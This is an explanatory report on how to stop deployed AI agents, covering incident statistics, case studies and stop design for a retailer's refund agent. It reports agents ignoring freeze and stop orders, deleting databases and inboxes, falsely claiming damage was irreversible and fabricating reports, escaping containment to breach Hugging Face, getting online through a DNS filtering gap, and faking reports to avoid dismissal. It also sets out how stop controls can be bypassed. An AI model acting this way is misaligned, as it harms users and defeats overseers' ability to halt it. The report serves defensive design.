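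Once the harness accepts the order, it should stop sending requests to the model and reject any remaining tool calls. This works whether the model complies with the order, resists it or misinterprets it. As Perez points out, a model's resistance has no effect unless the surrounding software acts on the model's output. The agent must not have permission to change that software or its credentials. Staff can still ask the agent to finish the email it is writing, as long as the harness cuts the agent off at a fixed deadline.

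## What happened when deployed AI systems had to be stopped

In laboratory tests of shutdown, someone always gives the order to stop, but in deployment the harm may be over before anyone notices it, or the person who notices may have no way to stop the system. Perez conducted the largest study of how often harmful AI systems are stopped and who stops them. Detailed accounts of a few recent cases help explain why stops fail.

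### How 1,213 incidents ended

The study uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses involving AI systems, from chatbots to cars. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop rules for classifying incidents. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently applied the rules to the other 1,400. The rules covered whether the AI system was central to the harm, what stopped it, and whether a stop would have been feasible. AI was only incidental in 187 incidents, which left 1,213.

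In 972 of these (80%), nothing stopped the system. The table shows what did so in the other 241.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

The technical cut-off is the closest thing to a kill switch, and it was the least common.

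The study defines a stop narrowly. In 2016, a security robot collided with a small child in a Californian shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the study doesn't count this as a stop because the harm was already complete. It also doesn't count Grok's outburst about South Africa as a case with a stop, although xAI corrected the prompt the same day. Many harms, such as a car crash, are over before anyone can react, so the 80% doesn't mean that four in five harmful systems kept running indefinitely.

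In 340 of the 972 incidents where the system was not stopped, Perez found that a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, no stop was available, but one could have been created. In 506 of those, the technology existed but nobody had the legal authority to carry out or compel a stop. American courts, for example, kept using COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, for years after critics had documented its errors, because no institution was responsible for suspending it. In the remaining 126, the technology needed for a stop had not yet been built.

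The pattern was reversed for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. The missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases. This is weak evidence about agents like the retailer's, because 15 of those 30 cases involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents.

The figures also suggest that people often don't use a stop when one is available. The database had 120 incidents with agentic systems, and about 38 ended in a stop. In 35 others no stop was available, and in the remaining 47 or so one was available but nobody used it. Those 47 make up 57% of the agentic incidents that didn't end in a stop, compared with 35% for AI systems in general. In ISACA's poll, most respondents didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system, which may be part of the reason.

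Agentic systems were still stopped more often than non-agentic tools, in 32% of incidents compared with 18%. This may be because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems pose greater risks, but the data aren't enough to tell which.

Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In the other incident, Grok kept bringing up South Africa despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither is good evidence of the self-preservation that theorists worry about, and Grok's behaviour had begun with a change to its prompt. But the low number is only modest reassurance, because a system could not have shown resistance in incidents where nobody tried to stop it.

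### How far the figures can be trusted

The database contains only reported incidents, which are an unknown share of the total. Because it mainly records things that went wrong, it would show a low rate of stopping even if most stops worked. It includes near misses, so some successful stops appear, but a stop that quietly prevents harm is less likely to be reported. The mix of incidents is also unrepresentative, because the database favours recent events, with a median date in 2024, and visible harms such as deepfakes.

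The coding has weaknesses too. The two models initially agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. These rates correspond to scores of 0.46 and 0.32, respectively, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez notes that this scale understates agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they did here.

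The two models agreed less often on a system's autonomy and the type of harm than on what had stopped the system. The findings about agents therefore depend on the least reliable classifications. Perez settled the models' disagreements about agentic systems and physical harm, and also re-examined 24 cases on which the models had agreed, changing the classifications of five. Those 24 were chosen because they were difficult, so the error rate is probably lower in other cases, but the five changes show that both models can make the same mistake.

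Some of the source reports were incomplete. It is also hard to distinguish a stop that nobody used from one that didn't exist, which weakens the comparison between the 47 agentic incidents and the 35.

The claim that legal authority was usually missing deserves the most caution. Perez has no figure for how often the models agreed on it. The claim also depends heavily on a rule that counts harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, on the reasoning that victims mainly lack a legal remedy that works across borders. But no technology can reliably screen out such content in advance, so one could reasonably call many of these gaps technical. The breakdown by autonomy and type of harm was exploratory and not part of Perez's preregistered plan.

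The overall pattern held among the incidents on which both models had agreed from the start. Resolving the contested cases the other way would raise the share of incidents without a stop from 80% to about 86%. The 80% figure therefore describes the database fairly, but it does not measure how often operators fail when they try to stop an agent, which would require a record of attempts.

Accounts of individual cases are better evidence of why a stop fails. Four causes recur in the cases below:

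- Someone sends the stop as a message to the model.
- Nobody knows whose agent it is.
- A halt at one site leaves work running at another.
- The damage outlasts the halt.

### Stops sent as messages

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business network SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that sells AI coding tools. He had told the agent to freeze the code, meaning to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces a post dated 18 July in which Lemkin wrote that the deletion had happened the day before and that the agent had been "constantly ignoring code freezes".

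The freeze was only an instruction, so the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. By the time Lemkin found out, the deletion had finished. According to SFist (2025), he also accused the agent of fabricating reports and user data to cover up what had happened.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the deletion could not be reversed. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also reverses changes to the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the company had backups and a one-click restore, according to Dhaka Stream. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit recovered the data.

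Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Replit then separated development databases from live ones, which protects the live data even if an agent ignores its instructions. The false claim about recovery also shows that an agent's answer about whether its damage is reversible is generated text that may be wrong, so staff should check the backups themselves before they give up on the data.

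In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had a similar experience with OpenClaw, an agent that ran on her own Mac mini. After it had handled a small test inbox well for weeks, she connected it to her larger, real inbox and asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete. According to TechBriefly (2026), she also told it, "don't action until I tell you to".

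According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said that the agent lost this instruction when the harness condensed its context to save space. The agent began deleting emails. Screenshots transcribed by Willison show her asking at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, while it ran commands to clear out the inbox. She repeatedly ordered it to stop from her phone, with no effect, and then ran to the Mac mini. In a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she told the agent that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

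The public accounts don't establish whether the model read Yue's messages and carried on, or whether the harness held them back until the model had finished. Either way, the messages she sent from her phone didn't stop the agent, and she had to use a control on another machine. The retailer's staff have the same problem if they can reach their agent only through a chat window.

TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Goldman (2026) reports that it deleted the entire inbox. One of the commands in the screenshots moved emails to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so Yue could probably recover many of them.

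The agent apologised and promised not to do it again, but the promise was unreliable because the harness could drop it from the context, just as it had dropped the original instruction. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", but weeks of success on the test inbox would have reassured most people. The test inbox was apparently too small to reveal the problem.

### An agent that nobody recognised

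OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Unlike Yue, Hugging Face had to stop the agents without knowing whose they were. The timeline below combines OpenAI's technical report with Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | First action by the agents that Hugging Face later recovered |
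| 13 July | Last recovered action |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach, source unknown |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find a connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

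Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security signals. Its staff removed the agents' access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). None of this required the agents' cooperation or knowledge of who was running them.

The agents had been inside for about two and a half days, partly over a weekend. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend slowed its response.

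Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. On 19 July, six days after the last recovered action on those systems, agents in OpenAI's research environment were still breaking through OpenAI's internal controls. Only OpenAI could halt them, and it did not yet know that its agents were involved in the Hugging Face breach.

The companies linked the activity to OpenAI's agents when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. This happened 11 days after the first recovered action and four days after the public announcement. If Hugging Face had been able to identify the operator from the agents' traffic, a phone call to the operator might have stopped the activity at its source.

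OpenAI's first announcement overstated its role in detecting the breach. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The later technical report shows that the alert came after Hugging Face had contained and disclosed the breach, and that staff initially saw no connection between the two. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped.

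Stopping everything at OpenAI took several more days. Staff stopped the active runs of the test soon after the alert and blocked the test completely on 20 July. By 23 July, they had reported that every job using the research model's family was shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model itself. But it did not have a complete list of what was running, and on 29 July it found another version from the same family still running with little traffic and shut that down too.

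Hugging Face also had trouble using AI models to investigate. The commercial models it tried refused to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events because it contained real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. It advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

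OpenAI paused research jobs that could run code or use tools with possible internet access, and reviewed each one before letting it resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring had previously covered only the jobs the company considered riskiest. It now covers all reinforcement learning and all tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

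### An alert that did not halt the agent

Soon after the new monitoring began, on 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run reached the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the times from OpenAI's incident report. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

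About 2 hours and 42 minutes therefore passed between the agent's first successful question and the halt, and detection took only 12 minutes of that. Under the 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm that OpenAI announced in August, the run would have ended after about 45 minutes. However, the limit covers only the most serious alerts, and this one may have ranked lower.

OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models and decided not to resume training that model. It has since described a central system for tracking and stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system goes down, it is designed to stop the models' output. That addresses the September failure, in which the agent kept running because the automatic stop had not worked.

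The 35 seconds start only after a person or system has decided to intervene. A faster switch would have saved a lot of time if staff spent most of those two and a half hours looking for a way to end the run, but little if they spent most of them deciding what to do.

### A stop that reached every customer

Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 was much faster, but it cut off every customer, although the US government had asked only for a ban on foreign nationals. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, and Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic also withdrew Mythos 5, a related version with fewer safeguards, which took a defensive tool away from a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

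Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the government seemed to be worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and said other public models could find them too. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but argued that this evidence did not justify withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people. The directive is unpublished, so most of what is known about it comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome. However, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

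The repair took much longer than the halt. Anthropic trained a classifier to block the demonstrated method, the government validated the fix, and access returned in stages until the worldwide release on 1 July. Perez considers such staged reopening valuable and notes that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect it.

A business that runs its agent on a withdrawn model gets no warning of such a stop, which can interrupt the agent at any point in its work. The directive reached Anthropic at 10:21 on a Friday night, British time. If the retailer's agent had been using Fable 5, it would have lost its model partway through the inbox, perhaps after requesting a refund but before emailing the customer. Although Anthropic could stop the model for everyone, the retailer would have had to bring its workflow to a safe state itself.

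### Damage that outlasts the halt

Some agents do their damage before anyone could plausibly intervene. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. A person would have needed that long just to notice the problem and find the right button, and even OpenAI's 35-second system would have been too slow.

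In October 2026, an AI agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a season of a Swedish reality competition show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* says that the agent had access to the production server and that months of work were lost. Switching the agent off after the deletion would not have restored the season.

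Lemkin's loss looked just as bad on the day, but Replit could restore his database. The lasting damage an agent does can therefore depend more on backups than on how quickly someone stops it. But backups can't undo the theft of credentials. Hugging Face had to replace its stolen credentials because the agents' copies would have kept working after the agents had stopped.

The retailer's payment queue gives staff some time to catch a bad refund, but the agent's emails go out immediately. If the agent wrongly tells 300 customers that their refunds are on the way, stopping it will prevent more of these emails, but staff will still have to write to those 300 customers.

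## Emergency stops in factories, process plants and financial trading

Factories, chemical plants and trading firms had to stop dangerous, fast-moving systems long before anyone deployed an AI agent. Much of what they learned applies to agents, but some of it depends on physical properties of machines that have no equivalent in software.

### The button on a machine

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard ISO 13850, sets requirements for emergency stops on most machines. A single human action must trigger the stop. It must be available at all times and override every other function, without impairing protective functions such as fire suppression. The stop must stay in effect until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine.

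The design must also let people press the button without first considering the consequences. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller shouldn't have to wonder whether stopping the machine will drop a load on someone else. A platform that can only stop all of the kitchen retailer's agents at once does not meet this requirement.

For machines that work together, the European Union's machinery rules require the stop controls to also stop related equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous. The same requirement would suit an AI agent with helpers. The rules don't require an emergency stop if it wouldn't reduce the risk, for example because it wouldn't stop the machine any sooner. Both the EU and ISO treat the emergency stop as a backup to guards and other safeguards.

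Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises the three categories of stop in another standard, IEC 60204-1. The robot arm example in the table comes from a controller manual reproduced in ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*.

| Category | What happens | Example | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | A conveyor belt loses power and coasts to a halt | Killing the harness mid-task |
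| 1 | The machine stops under control, then power goes off | A robot arm brakes with its own motors and loses power about a second later | Letting the current tool call finish, then cutting the agent off |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and keeps its power | A machine tool waits between two parts while its motors hold it in position | Pausing the agent but leaving its credentials valid |

According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, only categories 0 and 1 are suitable when there is danger. A machine that still has power could move again after a fault or a stray command. Similarly, a paused agent that still has valid credentials could resume work because of a bug.

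The comparison with a conveyor belt fails because shutting down the retailer's harness doesn't stop the payment queue. A belt without power soon stops moving, which ends the danger from its movement.

### Why operators can't simply switch off a plant

In a refinery or chemical plant, equipment often has to keep running to control hazards. For example, some chemicals give off heat as they react, so pumps have to circulate cooling water around them. If someone cuts all power, the reaction may continue without cooling until the pressure bursts the vessel. Perez describes the alternative as a sequenced shutdown, in which trained operators and automatic systems stop the plant in a set order.

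Process plants have several layers of protection. Operators respond to alarms first. If a measurement such as pressure still crosses a threshold, an automatic safety system shuts the process down. Relief valves and physical containment are further layers. The safety system normally has its own sensors, logic and valves, so a fault in the plant's ordinary controls doesn't disable it. It also does much less than those controls, which makes it easier to test.

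The first layer depends on people interpreting alarms correctly. In 2014, alarms at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, warned of high pressure, but staff attributed it to a familiar problem with water in the pipes. The actual cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

Engineers commonly design plants to shut down when the signal is lost. For example, an electric current holds a valve open against a spring, and the safety system cuts the current to close the valve. A severed cable also cuts the current, so the plant doesn't keep running when the safety system can no longer control the valve. Perez notes that this is the dominant practice, though the industry's standard doesn't require it. The disadvantage is that a broken wire can halt a healthy plant. Engineers also have to choose the safe default for each part separately, since a cooling pump may need to keep running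 when a fuel valve closes.

Some safety rules treat a missing signal as a reason to stop. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, a driver who ran over a small explosive warning charge had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. The EU's machinery rules require remote-controlled mobile machines to stop automatically if they receive no validation signal within a set time.

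A stopped system can still be dangerous if something has to keep running to hold it in place. In July 2013, an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes to hold it. Air brakes were also holding the train, but they needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died.

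Suddenly halting the retailer's agent, like suddenly halting a plant, leaves work half finished, and a stop outside the model is like a plant's separate safety system. But the retailer's payment queue is the opposite of fail-safe, because it pays out unless someone intervenes.

The comparison is weaker for detecting danger. Plant engineers can often define danger as a measurement above a limit, whereas an agent that refuses refunds because of a customer's postcode may produce normal-looking numbers. A capable agent might also look for a way round the safety system, which chemicals can't do. People can attack a plant's safety system, though. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, that was designed to reprogram the safety controllers in a Saudi petrochemical plant. They found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Even a separate safety system therefore needs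 protection from tampering.

### How often to test a stop

Emergency stops may go unused for years, so a fault can remain hidden until someone needs them. For a rarely used safeguard, safety engineers estimate the risk with this formula:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ (rate of undetected faults × time between tests) ÷ 2

The rate includes only faults that would stop the safeguard from working and that only a test would reveal. A fault can occur at any point between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval, which is why the formula divides by 2.

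Suppose a stop develops one hidden fault every two years, or 0.5 a year:

yearly tests: 0.5 × 1 ÷ 2 = 25%

monthly tests: 0.5 × (1 ÷ 12) ÷ 2 ≈ 2%

The same stop therefore fails in about one emergency in four with yearly tests, but only one in 48 with monthly tests. The formula makes several assumptions:

- Faults occur at a constant rate and are rare compared with tests. Yearly tests already stretch this assumption, and an exact calculation gives 21% instead of 25%.
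- Every test finds any fault that is present, and staff repair it immediately.
- The test itself doesn't damage the safeguard or put it out of service for long.
- Emergencies come at random times and don't themselves cause the fault.
- There is only one safeguard, with no backup.

The assumption about perfect tests matters a great deal. Suppose the monthly test can detect only 80% of the faults, and nobody finds the rest for five years. The average probability of failure over those five years is then about:

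0.4 × (1 ÷ 12) ÷ 2 + 0.1 × 5 ÷ 2 ≈ 27%

That is slightly worse than running a perfect test once a year. A retailer that tests its stop only on an idle agent could have this problem, because the test would never show whether the stop reaches helpers or queued refunds.

Software also fits the first assumption badly, because it often breaks when someone changes it rather than wearing out like a valve. The retailer's stop might work on Monday and fail on Tuesday because a colleague has replaced the key to the payment account. Its staff should therefore test the stop after relevant changes as well as on a schedule, and treat the 2% as an illustration, not a forecast. An emergency can also disable the stop, for example if a runaway agent overloads the server that hosts the stop.

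### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated trading is closer to the work of AI agents, because the software acts quickly through systems that belong to other companies. Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a malfunction in its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

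| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using a trading function called Power Peg but leaves its code on the servers |
| 2005 | Knight moves the code that tells Power Peg when an order is complete, and doesn't retest Power Peg |
| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installs new code, but a technician misses one of the eight servers |
| 1 August, from 8:01 a.m. | An internal system sends staff 97 emails that mention the error "Power Peg disabled"; nobody acts on them |
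| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and senior staff notice unusually large holdings building up |
| Next 45 minutes or so | Staff look for the cause while the router keeps sending orders |

The new code reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg. On the eighth server, that setting still started Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. The router produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

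Knight had monitoring, but it wasn't connected to any mechanism for stopping trading. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't block further orders. The main monitoring screen sent no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally.

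While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse. A rollback helps only if the earlier version is safe, whereas disconnecting the router would have stopped the bad orders whatever the cause. Disconnecting it would have been disruptive, since the router handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, but the SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

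Even after the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. Its loss came from these positions, and the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that it brought the company close to bankruptcy.

EU rules require algorithmic trading firms to have a "kill functionality". Under Article 12, in the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it uses. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU markets regulator ESMA, explains that firms can use a combination of switches and procedures instead of one button in a single piece of software, as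 long as a single decision can withdraw all the orders at once.

Cancelling open orders would not have been enough at Knight, because millions of orders had already become trades and the router would have kept sending new ones until someone disconnected it. Having a rule also doesn't ensure that firms follow it well. The UK's financial regulator reviewed ten trading firms under its version of these rules and found that compliance varied significantly and that testing and deployment had shortcomings, according to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*.

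For the retailer, a refund in the payment queue is like an unexecuted order, and a paid refund is like a completed trade. The comparison fails for the agent's emails, which staff can't withdraw. A trading firm can also limit its total exposure in dollars, but no dollar figure measures the harm from 300 misleading emails.

### A stop button that nobody pressed

On 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, just outside Boston. The machinery caught his clothing, which tightened around his throat. According to a transit authority statement in The Nightly's *Escalator accident*, anyone can stop an escalator with the red button marked "STOP" at either end.

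Perez reports that surveillance video shows riders passing a man on an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the emergency stop button. Two pulled at him briefly and then moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

On 31 July, the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. This time, the person ahead of her pressed the button, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), and she escaped with a hand injury. The transit authority had run a campaign about the buttons after the first accident. The campaign may have helped, but one rescue isn't enough evidence, especially since the second rider had someone close by.

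Making a stop button more obvious can also encourage misuse. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and cause falls. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled her.

Training people to use a stop doesn't necessarily mean they will. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation report that they do so in only about 3% of such cases. The retailer's staff could likewise know where the stop is and still not use it because they hope the agent will recover.

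The escalator was in some ways an easier case than an AI agent, because the danger was visible and everyone present was allowed to press the button. The retailer can't give its customers a button that halts all refunds, and a duplicate refund looks much like any other until someone compares it with the order record.

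## How to build a reliable stop for an agent's workflow

The kitchen retailer could still pay out duplicate refunds at 11:00 after staff shut down the harness at 10:40. A better stop would also halt the payment queue and the helper agents, and leave every case in a state that staff can repair. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) similarly say that people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent should have no way to tamper with the controls. Their report accompanies the Singapore Consensus, an AI safety research agenda with more than 100 contributors.

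### Where a halt can act

Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent. None of them stops everything.

| Place | What a halt there stops | What can continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | New text and new tool calls | Tool calls the model has already made | Provider |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The agent's use of that tool | The harness may retry, switch to another tool or take another route | Operator |
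| The server that runs the harness | The loop | The harness, if someone or something starts it again elsewhere | Operator or cloud host |
| The model's servers | All answers from the model | The harness, with tool calls already under way | Provider |
| The processors | Computing on chips that the controller can withhold | Chips already in use, because export controls cover buying them and not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
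| The power supply | The equipment on that supply | Everything the agent has set in motion elsewhere | Electricity company or data centre |

The tool interface is the retailer's best option for a stop, because the retailer controls it and every refund passes through it. The retailer has little control over processors and power, and Perez warns that cutting the power may also corrupt the logs that staff need afterwards.

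None of the six halts would recall a refund that the payment service has already accepted, or undo emails, orders and database changes that have already gone through. Perez calls this the blind spot of stopping. The retailer therefore needs separate controls for actions the agent has already sent to other systems.

Perez adds the channels between agents, which OpenAI overlooked before its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change.

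The retailer's equivalent is the task list the helpers take complaints from. If staff stop only the main agent, the helpers will keep working through the list, so staff should freeze the list too and keep a copy as evidence. They should send the stop order to the helpers by another route, because a frozen or compromised list can't deliver it reliably.

### A full stop in ten steps

Suppose the retailer has added a gateway, a separate program on its own machine that every tool call has to pass through. The gateway holds the payment key, so the harness can't reach the payment service without it. When someone notices the duplicate refunds at 10:40, a full stop would go like this:

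1. Authenticate the order. A shift manager logs in to a control page and chooses the refund agent and its helpers. The page checks the manager's authority and records the name and time.
2. Block new runs. The harness stops taking complaints from the inbox, and its timers go off. Otherwise new runs would start while staff were ending the old ones.
3. Refuse tool calls. The gateway rejects every call from the agent and its helpers, whatever the model writes.
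4. Revoke credentials. The payment service and email system stop accepting the agent's keys, which also blocks calls that go round the gateway.
5. Cancel queued and delegated work. Staff put the 11:00 payments on hold, freeze the task list and cancel any scheduled emails.
6. Settle the calls in progress. For each request that the gateway sent without getting a reply, staff find out whether it took effect.
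7. Preserve the logs and state. Staff copy the action log, the saved sessions, the agent's memory and the task list before anyone restarts or deletes a machine.
8. Confirm the halt independently. Staff check the payment service's own records for new requests and send a harmless test call with the old key, which should fail.
9. Reverse what they can, starting with duplicate refunds still in the queue.
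10. Approve the restart. Someone other than the person who made the fix checks it and every unfinished case, then issues new credentials.

One command should trigger steps 2 to 5, because doing them by hand could use up most of the 20 minutes. If staff have no such command and it is already 10:55, they should hold the payment queue first. Staff also need their own access to the payment service, since step 4 disables the agent's.

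Logging has to start long before the emergency, and the logs have to be kept where the agent can't write to them. Perez cites an experiment in which AI agents, acting as financial managers who faced dismissal, faked profit reports and overwrote the raw data. The retailer's agent has less reason to do this, but an ordinary bug can also overwrite a log.

Step 8 can be misleading when an agent acts only occasionally. If a helper wakes every half hour, ten minutes without a refund is weak evidence that it has stopped, so staff should keep checking for longer than the longest timer. Systems with little activity are easy to miss. OpenAI, for example, was late to discover that a model version with little traffic was still running.

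The gateway also has to cover every route out. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agent that got online in September used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. The agent could send questions to an outside chatbot through DNS. The retailer should block all outgoing traffic from the harness's machine by default and allow only the connections it needs.

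Retiring an agent permanently takes many of the same steps. Bengio and colleagues mention revoking its credentials, stopping its helpers and background tasks, and preserving evidence, but leave the methods to future research.

### Access that outlasts the order

Revoking an agent's credential may not cut off its access immediately. Many services accept a token, a temporary pass that an identity server issues to the agent. To save time, a service may check only that the token is genuine and hasn't expired, without checking with the identity server whether it has been revoked. If the agent receives a 15-minute token at 10:41 and staff revoke its access at 10:42, such a service will still accept the token until 10:56.

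Okta, which sells identity software, has a kill switch for agents that an administrator must operate by hand, disabling the agent's record, its linked application and the server that authorises it. These steps stop the agent from obtaining new tokens, but it may be able to keep working with a valid token it already holds. An operator should test whether it can before relying on the switch.

Tokens that expire sooner reduce the problem, and checking for revocation on every call removes it. MintMCP sells a gateway for tool calls that checks every call. Once an administrator flips its switch, the gateway rejects every call routed through it, and existing sessions fail at their next request. The check adds a short delay to each call and can itself fail. If it does, the gateway must either refuse every call or let every call through, and for refunds it should refuse them.

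Control Room is OpenAI's system for stopping research jobs. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the software that runs the model checks a job's permission whenever the job requests more output. It stores the results of recent checks to save time, so a job that has just lost its permission can continue for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

Operators can also give an agent a lease, a permission that expires unless something outside the agent renews it. For example, the retailer's control service could renew the agent's permission every 20 seconds, for 60 seconds at a time. The renewals end if staff order a stop, the control service crashes, or somebody cuts its connection. The gateway then starts rejecting calls within a minute, even if a stop order never reaches it. The harness must not renew its own lease, because a faulty agent could then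 keep itself running.

Perez describes a proposal to apply the same idea to AI chips, which would need a periodically renewed licence key to keep working. That could let a regulator or manufacturer stop a system whose operator won't cooperate, but it is far beyond what a shop needs.

The drawback of a lease is that a fault in the control service halts a healthy agent. OpenAI accepts this risk with Control Room, which blocks research jobs by default whenever it fails.

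The retailer could treat its payment queue the same way. Its gateway could hold the refunds and pass them to the payment service just before 11:00, but only if the control service had confirmed within the last five minutes that no stop was in force. A failure would then delay customers' refunds instead of letting bad ones through.

### Requests without a reply

Suppose the gateway forwards a £38 refund a second before the stop, and the connection breaks before the payment service replies. The log shows that the request went out but not whether it succeeded. If staff send it again, the customer may receive £76.

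An idempotency key, a unique label that the gateway attaches to an intended action, prevents duplicate payments. If the payment service receives a second request with the same key, it returns the earlier result and doesn't pay again. During a stop, however, staff should look up the key instead of resending the request, because if the first request never arrived, resending it would create a refund they may not want.

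Whether the key prevents a duplicate refund depends on how the harness builds it. The retailer's agent has been deciding again to refund orders it has already refunded. If the harness creates a new key for every tool call, the payment service will treat the two requests as different refunds and pay both. If the harness builds the key from the order number and the item, the second refund will fail, so this fault can't cost the retailer any money.

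A customer who bought two kettles may be due two refunds, so that kind of key needs a separate identifier for each kettle. Some services also delete keys after a while, so the gateway should keep its own list.

### Reversing completed actions

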